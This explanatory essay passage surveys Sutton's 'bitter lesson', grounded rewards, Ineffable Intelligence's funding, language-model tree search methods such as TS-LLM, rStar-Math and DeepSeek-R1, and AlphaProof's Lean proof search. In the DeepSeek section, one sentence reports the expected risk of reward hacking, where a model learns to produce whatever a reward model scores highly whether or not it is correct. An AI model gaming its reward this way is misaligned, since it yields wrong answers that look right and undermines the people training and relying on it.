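Sutton's views on transfer complicate citing him in support of general reasoning. Patel raised his friend Toby Ord's point that MuZero, like AlphaZero, needed separate training for each game. Sutton answered that the idea itself has no such restriction. He said that a person lives in one world, in which chess and Atari are different situations, and that MuZero's developers had not tried to build a single agent for all the games. But he then said that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". In his view, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters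 during training) finds a solution to the problems it is given, and nothing in it favours solutions that also work on new problems. He said that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers experimented until they found a design that did.

Patel offered the models' progress from sums to Olympiad problems as a counterexample. Sutton was unconvinced, partly because nobody knows exactly what the models had seen in training, and partly because a problem with only one solution does not test whether a system would choose the better of several. His scepticism covers deep learning in general, so it counts equally against the strong and moderate claims.

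### Grounded rewards

In April 2025, five months before the interview, Silver and Sutton described what should follow training on human text. Their central idea is the grounded reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action in its environment. They contrast it with prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before it has had any consequences. In their simplest example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while a user who bakes the cake and reports whether it tasted good is providing a grounded reward. Both signals come from people, so a grounded reward can still rely on human feedback.

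A general assistant can't pursue one fixed signal for every user, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that computes the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Silver and Sutton call the training process bi-level optimisation. At the lower level the agent learns to raise the reward based on these measurements, while at the upper level the user's reports of satisfaction gradually change how the network computes it. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

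Silver and Sutton acknowledge what human data achieved. In their account, reinforcement learning agents trained in simulators mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, but failed to move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. Models trained on text gained that breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They want to combine the two strengths, and they think existing technology is already a sufficient foundation. They cite AlphaProof and the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on reasoning as early successes, and both systems began with human data. Sutton's later remark that language models start "in the wrong place" therefore goes further than his paper with Silver, which is compatible with the moderate claim.

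Grounded signals can be slow. If a million students each took three language exams a year, an educational assistant would need almost fifteen years to collect as many results as AlphaZero got from nine hours of chess. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, and they count this as a safety benefit because the time needed for work such as drug trials might slow AI systems that were improving themselves. But learning at AlphaZero's pace requires a fast simulation, which brings back the gap between simulation and reality that their game-playing agents never crossed. A signal such as heart rate also may not measure what the user wants.

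### Objections to the argument

Sutton chose his cases after he knew how they had turned out. He names no field in which researchers applied enormous computing power to search or learning and failed, and without the failures nobody can estimate how often this approach succeeds. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider, points to tasks where human understanding still works better. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and according to Nielsen, better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large whole numbers.

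Nielsen also thinks that Sutton misdescribes Deep Blue. The machine searched about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file when the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, and he guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost to it badly on the hardware of 1997.

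AlphaZero later beat Stockfish without handcrafted features, which is a good reply to the chess example. The calculator and factoring examples are unlike reasoning in language because people can specify the right procedure for them exactly. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the lesson applies more to fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That restriction would exclude physics problems where building in known symmetries makes learning much easier, but it would still include ordinary argument, for which nobody has written down adequate rules.

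The hardest counterexample to answer comes from Silver and Sutton's own account of the field's history. Agents that learned from experience in simulators scaled impressively, but researchers largely abandoned them for models trained on human text, because those models could do many more things. The method that absorbed human knowledge won on breadth. Sutton can reply that the contest isn't over, since his thesis is only about which methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" gives no date, so the thesis doesn't help a researcher decide what to work on for the next five or ten years. In the invented example above, the learning program caught up after five doublings, but it would have needed forty if it had gained 3 points per doubling instead of 10.

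Another criticism is that supposedly general methods still depend on human design. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), written a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the success of neural networks in labelling images depended on convolution, which people designed so that a network recognises an object wherever it appears in the frame. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would multiply training costs by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and collect and label the data. Brooks argues that this only moves human ingenuity to another place, where it isn't counted.

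He gave an example of what goes wrong when designers leave something out. A network trained for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that error, because they know that stop signs are red and they perceive colours as stable in changing light. The network did not have this ability built in and had not learned it from tens of millions of training images.

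Sutton's defenders can answer that the kind of knowledge people build into these systems has changed. Convolution encodes one very general fact about images, whereas a program that looks for edges and cylinders encodes a theory of what objects are. Sutton himself mentions convolution in his account of modern vision and apparently sees no problem with it. AlphaZero is a clearer case, because its developers supplied the rules, the network design and the search procedure but no strategy. This defence works less well for language models. For these models to learn from verifiers, people must write the tests, design the tasks and decide what counts as success, and this work grows with the number of subjects. The network that Silver and Sutton propose for computing rewards is meant to automate part of it.

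Brooks also wanted researchers to count the total cost, including money, energy and carbon emissions. He contrasted the roughly 2,500 watts that computers in self-driving cars consume with the 20 watts of a human brain, and he reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. If computation stops getting cheaper, the first step of Sutton's argument fails. Nielsen agrees that the trend is weakening but guesses that computing power per unit of cost could still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through advances such as specialised chips and three-dimensional manufacturing. How much each further increase would improve reasoning has to be measured.

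Search requires a way to predict what would follow each action, which the rules provide in chess and Go. Sutton's essay recommends search as a general method but does not say where a simulator would come from in a field without exact rules. In the interview, he said the agent learns one. He described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. The agent learns this model from everything it observes, of which reward is only a small part. Silver and Sutton call it a world model. In their example, a health assistant predicts how a user's sleep would change after it recommends a gym or a podcast, and chooses accordingly.

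MuZero is the best precedent, and its Atari results are a warning because extra search helped little where its learned model was less accurate. Small errors also accumulate over a long plan, as they do over the steps of a long solution.

A computer can simulate the next state of a document perfectly by appending the new token, but this doesn't show whether a bridge described in the document would stand up. In mathematics and programming, a machine can calculate the consequences that matter, but for most other subjects it needs a model of the world. Patel believes that language models already contain the best world models anyone has built. Sutton believes that they model what people say about the world, which would make them an unreliable basis for search.

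The last objection is that Sutton's argument also counts against AlphaZero itself. People designed the formula its search uses to choose moves, and they set the constants. Sutton wants machines to find good approximations by their own methods, "not by us", and a fixed search procedure looks like a human theory of how to think ahead. Silver and Sutton come close to this conclusion when they argue that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought and that a self-learning system could discover better ones. A model that learns from reward how to use its chain of thought might invent its own way of searching, with backtracking and comparison where they help. DeepSeek trained a model roughly this way, without a search tree, in work that Silver and Sutton praise.

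The bitter lesson supports learning more clearly than it supports AlphaZero's particular form of search. Sutton names search and learning as the two scalable methods, and the same tree search procedure handled chess, shogi, Go and, in MuZero, 57 Atari games, so it can't contain much knowledge of any of them. But all those games have a manageable set of distinct actions and a clear score. A developer who applies tree search to an essay has to decide what counts as one step, how many alternatives to try and how to score an unfinished argument. Those decisions add human assumptions about reasoning, which a learned procedure could in principle avoid.

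### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a very large bet on the strong claim. It raised 1.1 billion dollars in its seed round, at a valuation of 5.1 billion dollars including the new money. In *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, called it Europe's largest seed financing to date. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Quartz (2026) listed Nvidia, Google, Index Ventures, DST Global and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the other participants. The government fund invested alongside the British Business Bank and gives the start-ups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

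The money shows that investors have confidence in Silver, but it is much weaker evidence about his method. Some of them have other reasons to invest, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that Ineffable will use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that Ineffable had chosen to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google's cloud service.

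George Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the company in London in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. In September, the company gave six new recruits the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Lasse Espeholt had helped build Google's weather prediction models, Alexandre Laterre had led research at the London company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham had been a partner at Flying Fish, one of the company's first investors. Oh will run reinforcement learning.

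The stated method uses no human data. Silver told NVIDIA that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know, and that systems that discover new knowledge must learn from experience. Sequoia Capital describes a system that will learn everything through its own experience, "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs". Starting with motor skills may help with coverage, because random movements in a simulated body will occasionally achieve something. The company's public descriptions don't explain how the system would get from motor skills to a legal argument or a proof.

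NVIDIA, describing the joint engineering work, says reinforcement learning puts more pressure on memory and on the connections between chips than pretraining does. Pretraining sends a fixed set of data through the network, whereas a reinforcement learning system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop. The two companies started with NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell hardware. They expect the system to learn from forms of experience quite different from human language, and say it may need new network designs and training algorithms.

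The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* places Silver among several prominent researchers who doubt that current language models can reach superintelligence. They include Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and sees continual learning as a missing piece. But many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind still expect language models to make much more progress.

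*The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ineffable had no product in September 2026, and no published result from the company had appeared in the news by 4 December. That is little evidence either way for a company barely a year old. Constantin also describes its agents as learning by acting inside simulated worlds. Someone has to build those worlds and decide what they reward, so they will probably involve the human design that Brooks wanted to count. Success inside a simulation would repeat what AlphaZero and AlphaStar achieved, unless the agent's skill also held up on problems outside it.

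## Tree search over ordinary text

Ordinary text lacks most of the conditions that helped AlphaZero. To search over it, a developer has to choose what counts as a move, decide when a text is finished, and find a way to estimate the value of an unfinished one.

### Moves and finished states

In most work on mathematical reasoning, an action adds a whole step of the solution instead of a single token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step as a sentence or paragraph, and a finished state as one that contains a final answer. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) typically treats one sentence as a step.

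The size of the tree depends on how large each step is. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes answers 200 tokens long.

| Action | Options at each point | Choices in a row | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 50,000 | 200 | about 10⁹⁴⁰ |
| One of 50 candidate tokens | 50 | 200 | about 10³⁴⁰ |
| One of 6 sampled sentences, 20 tokens each | 6 | 10 | about 60 million |
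| One of 6 sampled paragraphs, 50 tokens each | 6 | 4 | 1,296 |

For comparison, 250 choices at each of 150 turns in Go give about 10³⁶⁰ sequences.

The last two trees are small only because the program samples six candidates at each point and ignores everything else the model might have written. If one in ten of the sentences the model would write next is useful, six samples include at least one useful sentence 47 percent of the time, and twenty samples do so 88 percent of the time. Sampling also takes more computation than listing moves, because writing six sentences of 20 tokens takes 120 runs of the network, while AlphaZero runs its network once per position.

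*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for choosing the size of a step. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, and big enough for a judge to tell whether it helps. By this rule, a whole book is too big and a single token is usually too small.

Judging a finished text is also harder than scoring a finished game. A program can check solutions to the mathematics problems in a training set against the known answers, but a user's question comes with no answer, so the system has to estimate whether even a finished solution is right.

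### Asking the model to judge itself

Yao and colleagues had the language model itself, GPT-4, judge partial solutions. In one of their tests, the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each step was one equation, so three steps finished a game. GPT-4 proposed equations, then rated each one three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The program kept the five best partial solutions at every step, which is simpler than MCTS.

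On 100 relatively hard games, an ordinary chain of thought succeeded 4 percent of the time and Tree of Thoughts 74 percent. When GPT-4 wrote 100 chains for each game, at least one chain was right in 49 percent of the games. About 60 percent of the chains had already failed after the first equation, and a model that only writes forward can't undo a bad start. The comparison counted the partial solutions each method visited, which is a rough measure because it leaves out the compute GPT-4 used to rate them.

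In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used MCTS with a single model that both proposed actions and predicted the state each action would lead to. In a mathematics problem, for example, an action was a sub-question and the state was the set of values worked out so far. Their method, RAP, took most of its rewards from the model's own outputs, such as the probability it gave to an action, how often its repeated answers agreed, and the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a step was correct.

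RAP's best-known result came from Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model must rearrange blocks into given stacks. RAP solved 64 percent of the problems on average, while chain-of-thought prompting with the same model failed on almost all of them. But the program offered the model only legal moves and rewarded each state for the number of goal conditions it met. These additions make Blocksworld close to a board game with a handwritten evaluation, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended reasoning.

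A model that misunderstands a problem may misjudge its own steps for the same reason. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* by running the Tree of Thoughts search with one policy and three judges. The policy was LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on worked solutions.

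| Judge | GSM8K (school word problems) | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, trained as a value function | 52.5% | 64.8% |

Search with the prompted 7B judge gave worse results than no search. Bad value estimates cause the same failure in AlphaZero. The trained judge did far better than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model.

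### A learned value function

Feng and colleagues built the trained judge into a system called TS-LLM, which follows AlphaZero closely:

1. The policy writes solutions to training problems, and a program marks them against the known answers.
2. A value function learns to predict, from each partial solution, the mark that the whole solution received. A second model, the outcome reward model, learns to score finished solutions.
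3. MCTS searches for solutions to the training problems, using PUCT, learned values and visit counts as AlphaZero does, over a small set of sampled sentences.
4. The policy trains on the successful solutions that the search found, and the two judges train on the successes and failures together.

AlphaZero's policy learns from the search's probabilities for every move, while TS-LLM's policy learns only to reproduce the text of solutions that worked.

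Search uses more compute than writing one answer, so it should be compared with plain sampling on a similar budget. In plain sampling, the policy writes several complete answers and the outcome reward model helps choose among them. The figures in brackets are average tokens per problem.

| Task | One answer | Plain sampling | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% | 52.3% (500) | 51.9% (561) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 50.6% (684) | 63.3% (412) |
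| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | 48.8% | 83.2% (273) | 99.4% (190) |
| Chess endgames (win rate) | 58.1% | 73.8% (782) | 96.9% (797) |

MCTS clearly did best on the three tasks that most resemble games. On the word problems, which are closest to ordinary reasoning, it did no better than plain sampling. Ten plain samples, using about 1,000 tokens, reached 56.4 percent there, more than any single tree search. Token counts also understate the computation that tree search needs, because they leave out running the value function. When Feng and colleagues measured running time, tree search was less efficient than ten plain samples, though they had not optimised their code.

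The width of the tree mattered more on some tasks than on others. In the Game of 24, MCTS solved 41.6 percent of problems with 6 candidates at each point and 74.5 percent with 50. On GSM8K, going from 6 candidates to 10 made no difference.

In a fifth task, each action was a single token. A learned model of human preferences scored the text, and MCTS searched 64 tokens deep with up to 50 candidate tokens at each step. The search earned an average reward of 2.22, against 1.52 for the best of several plain samples, and ran the network about a third as many times. This shows that search over tokens is possible, although a higher preference score doesn't necessarily mean better text.

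The training loop had less effect. After one round on GSM8K, the policy's accuracy without search rose from 41.4 to 47.9 percent. Rejection sampling, a simpler method that samples many answers and trains on the correct ones, reached 47.5 percent with 100 samples. Feng and colleagues ran only one round, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gains would accumulate as AlphaZero's did.

AlphaLLM (Tian et al., 2024) added a component that writes new problems. MCTS searches for good answers to them, and a set of critics scores the answers so that the policy can learn from the best. The new problems serve the same purpose as self-play positions in Go, but they come without known answers, so AlphaLLM relies more heavily on its critics than TS-LLM does.

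### Process reward models and rStar-Math

A process reward model scores individual steps of a solution, so a search can use it as a value function. Accurate step scores for training it are hard to get. People can mark the steps, but this takes too much labour at scale. The automatic method is to have the policy complete a partial solution several times and count how often it gets the right answer. With eight completions, the estimate for a step whose true success rate is 75 percent is typically off by about 15 points, so the ranking of similar steps is unreliable. A wrong step can also lead to the right answer by luck.

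Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, reduced the problem by training on comparisons between steps, a method known as preference learning. At each point in a search tree, they picked the two candidate steps with the highest values among those that led to a correct answer, and the two with the lowest values among those that led to a wrong one. They then trained the judge to score the good step in each pair above the bad one, using the loss

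loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ and r₋ are the two scores and σ converts their difference into a probability. If the judge gives the good step 0.6 and the bad step −0.2, then σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the scores the other way round, the loss is 1.17. The judge never has to reproduce the noisy values themselves, only to put clearly better steps above clearly worse ones.

The full loop ran for four rounds on 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. At each step the policy wrote a sentence of reasoning and a piece of Python code. The program discarded any step whose code failed to run, but a step that correctly calculated the wrong quantity still passed. MCTS made 16 attempts at each problem and scored each finished solution +1 or −1 against the known answer. The two correct solutions with the highest average step values became training data for the next policy, and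 the comparisons became training data for the next judge. From the third round on, the judge also guided the search.

Guan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model scored 58.8 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and solved none of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school competition.

| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME, policy alone | AIME, with search |
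|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 78% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The policy improved in every round even without search, as expected from expert iteration. But with search, the judge contributed more to the results than the policy did. When Guan and colleagues paired the first-round policy with the fourth-round judge, the combination scored 87.0 percent on MATH, only 2.4 points below the final system.

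The comparison with plain sampling used the same final policy for both methods. In plain sampling, the policy wrote complete solutions and an outcome reward model chose the best. This reached 82.6 percent on MATH and 26.7 percent on AIME, against 89.4 and 50.0 percent for search. Both methods produced 8 finished solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME, but this does not equalise compute, because a tree search writes several candidates for each step and abandons most of them. Feng and colleagues had criticised earlier work for this kind of comparison. The AIME gap is also only seven problems.

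Search also produced better training data. A model trained on the fourth-round search solutions scored 78.4 percent on MATH without search, against 73.4 percent for one trained on solutions from rejection sampling. This 5-point advantage is far bigger than the 0.4 points in TS-LLM, but here too the compute differed. Rejection sampling drew 32 solutions per problem, while the search made up to 128 attempts at the hardest problems.

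Guan and colleagues' description of the policy and judge as "built from scratch" is generous, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, generated the first round's data, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. But by the fourth round, the 7B policy without search had surpassed its teacher, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on MATH (78.4 against 75.3 percent) and AIME (26.7 against 13.3 percent).

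### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

Also in January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which solved 79.8 percent of the same AIME problems in a single attempt with no search tree. The company trained it mainly by rewarding correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes two approaches that failed early in the project.

The first was an attempt to copy AlphaZero. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, used MCTS guided by a pretrained value model to search for answers, trained both models on the results and repeated the process. They gave two reasons why it did not scale. First, the search space of token sequences is exponentially larger than that of chess, and when they capped the number of continuations at each point, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, it was hard to train a value model that judged single steps accurately, and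 because that model guides every step of the search, its errors limited the whole process.

The second was training with a process reward model. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, correct or not. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken more compute than they thought the method was worth.

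The researchers state that their failures do not show that these methods cannot produce good reasoning models. They report that MCTS can improve answers when it has a pretrained value model, and that process reward models are useful for choosing among finished answers. However, they could not get the model to improve repeatedly through its own search.

DeepSeek's account of the failures gives no scores, model sizes or compute budgets, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the attempts were. Even reinforcement learning without search had failed on DeepSeek's early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and it worked only on models of 32 billion or more. If the researchers tried tree search only on the small models, its failure is weak evidence about the method.

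rStar-Math is the obvious counterexample, because its loop kept improving a 7B model for four rounds. Guan and colleagues had an easier task, however. They needed only mathematics with known answers, and their use of code gave them a natural unit for a step. DeepSeek wanted a method for general reasoning.

Of DeepSeek's reasons, the size of the search space looks most like a problem of execution. AlphaZero also explored only a tiny fraction of Go, and Feng and colleagues improved their results on one task by widening the tree. The value model is a deeper problem. A known answer corrects the value of a finished solution, but the value of a single step still has to be estimated from noisy completions, and on questions without known answers nothing corrects the value model at all. This limits the signal available to the search, and it would also limit any other method that learns from judgments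 of single steps.

There is also a practical reason to omit the tree: a long chain of thought can do some of the same searching. R1 checks its steps, backtracks and tries alternatives within one continuous text. A 7B model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output solved 55.5 percent of the AIME problems in one attempt, slightly more than the 53.3 percent that rStar-Math reached with 64 solutions per problem. The comparison favours DeepSeek's model, which learned from a far stronger teacher. When DeepSeek instead trained Qwen2-Math-7B by reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 22.3 percent in one attempt, while rStar-Math's search reached 43.3 percent with a policy built on the same base model. Explicit search therefore still seemed useful for small models without a strong teacher.

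### Tree search since R1

Some researchers have since moved tree search from answering questions to training. *DeepSearch* (2025) runs MCTS inside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that an automatic verifier accepts. The search is meant to find solutions when ordinary training has stopped making progress. *DeepSearch* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95 percent on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a claimed record for its size, while using 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. The result covers only one small model and one subject. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) trains a model while it is working on a problem, using MCTS to generate varied attempts for it to learn from.

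The general picture had changed little by late 2026. According to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), training with tree search can still produce only modest gains over methods like the one DeepSeek used for R1, which compare groups of sampled answers without building a tree. The paper attributes part of the problem to the visit count. In chess, two branches from a position are always different moves, but in text, four of six sampled sentences might express the same idea in different words. The program counts visits to each sentence separately, so PUCT gives each its own exploration bonus and the search uses simulations to explore the same idea four times.

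The proposed remedy is a learned count that similar decisions share, so that exploring one wording lowers the bonus for the others. The researchers tested it on models that use tools to solve mathematics problems and on agents that search for information. Both settings suit tree search because a program can usually repeat a calculation or query easily when it returns to try another branch.

Another approach keeps the tree out of the language model. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes training MuZero on games, turning its search records into prose comparisons, and teaching a language model to write such comparisons in its chain of thought.

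## Formal proof, where a program checks every step

DeepSeek gave up on tree search partly because nobody could reliably judge whether one step of ordinary reasoning was right. In formal mathematics, a program called a proof assistant checks the steps and accepts a proof only if each one follows from the rules of logic. DeepMind chose the proof assistant Lean for AlphaProof.

### A proof in Lean

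The first line below states the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The other three lines prove it.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption. The proof starts with one goal, Q ∧ P. The command `constructor` splits it into two goals, Q and then P. The next line proves Q from the second half of the assumption, and the last line proves P from the first half. No goals remain, so the proof is finished. If someone swapped the last two lines, Lean would reject the proof, because the first half of the assumption is P and the current goal is Q.

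Commands like these are called tactics. Some do far more than these three, such as `linarith`, which solves problems in linear arithmetic. Tactics build a single formal object that contains the whole argument. The kernel, a part of Lean, then checks that object. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

Formal proof gives mathematics most of the structure of a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), which describes AlphaProof, defines the state as the current assumptions and goals, and an action as a tactic written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns the next state, or an error if the move is illegal. The player wins when no goals remain. A program can also save any state and return to it later, as it can in chess.

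Proof search in Lean still differs from chess in some ways, starting with the lack of an opponent. Any string of text might be a tactic, so Lean can't list the legal moves in advance. A failed attempt ends when the search budget runs out rather than in a loss, and it doesn't show whether the theorem was false or merely hard to prove.

### Making 80 million problems

AlphaProof needed a huge supply of formal statements because each theorem is its own starting position, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board and self-play leads to all the other positions. People had written very few formal statements, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process known as auto-formalisation.

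Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then translated problems that already had an expert version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. Translations that passed were added to the model's training data. The finished model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem.

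On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60 percent of the time, but only 33 percent in combinatorics. Errors did little harm in training because AlphaProof could try either to prove or to disprove a statement. For example, if the original statement is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translator leaves out "greater than 2", the new statement is false, and AlphaProof can earn credit by disproving it with the number 2.

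The translation work used about 100,000 TPU-days of computation, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main training used.

### A search that must prove every branch

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned from about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person used there, taken from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics.

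The network has the same two outputs as AlphaZero's. Its policy writes candidate tactics, and its value function estimates how many tactics are still needed. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into subgoals, its value depends only on the one with the longest proof. If one subgoal needs 3 tactics and the other needs 7, the value is −7 instead of −10, which rewards the system for splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

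The search follows AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves, with four changes:

- The policy samples a few tactics at each new state instead of scoring every legal move. If the search keeps returning to a state, the policy samples more there.
- Lean runs every sampled tactic at once. The program discards tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same state, so it wastes little effort on one idea in several wordings, a persistent problem in ordinary text.
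- The search treats a choice between tactics differently from a split into subgoals. One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a split goal needs a proof of every part.
- AlphaZero searches again after each move it plays. AlphaProof never commits to a move and grows one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

The third change reverses part of the selection rule. AlphaProof converts the estimated number of remaining tactics, n, into a score Q = γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, for example, a subgoal 3 tactics from completion would have a Q of 0.81 and one 7 tactics away would have a Q of 0.53. The search favours tactics with a higher Q, but for unproven subgoals it uses 1 − Q, which is 0.19 and 0.47 here, so it favours the harder one. The split is useless if the harder subgoal has no proof, and it is better to find that out early.

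### The training loop

A scheduler picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others. Statements that AlphaProof always proves or never solves get low priority, and the scheduler allows a larger search after failures. This keeps the problems close to AlphaProof's level, much as self-play gave AlphaZero an evenly matched opponent.

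The network then trains on the states and tactics in the proofs and disproofs the search found. Unlike AlphaZero, which also learned from lost games, AlphaProof discards failed attempts. One training example in ten still comes from Mathlib.

Training made search much more efficient. With only 300 simulations, the final version solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems, more than earlier versions solved with far larger searches.

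For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the same loop on the original and its variants. For a claim about every whole number, a variant might cover only even numbers, and the tactics that work there may help with the rest. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

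| Average compute per problem | miniF2F (high-school competitions) | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier system on the Putnam problems, had solved 5.3 percent of them. AlphaProof eventually solved 75.7 percent of the past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3 percent of those in combinatorics. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked the concepts needed to state many of the questions.

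### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four of the Olympiad's six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

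DeepMind fixed AlphaProof's general training and settings before it saw the problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the proofs under the official rules and gave each one full marks.

The system had far more time than the students, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof trained on variants for two to three days for each problem it solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds once it had the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

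People also helped by translating the problems into Lean. One of the combinatorics problems was so hard to translate that the experts failed on the first day. Their help probably made little difference to the score, because in a side experiment the automatic system correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

Those three problems require an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98 percent for another, but only 7 percent for the hardest.

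### Provers without a tree

Researchers used tree search in formal proof well before AlphaProof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces expert iteration in Lean to Polu and colleagues, whose system solved 36.6 percent of miniF2F, and MCTS-style tree search to HyperTree Proof Search, which solved 41.0 percent. More recent open projects have made AlphaProof's approach available to other researchers. *NanoProof* (2026) closely follows AlphaProof's search algorithm, and *REAP* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 79.9 percent of miniF2F within 32 attempts, using a separate model to select useful theorems from the library.

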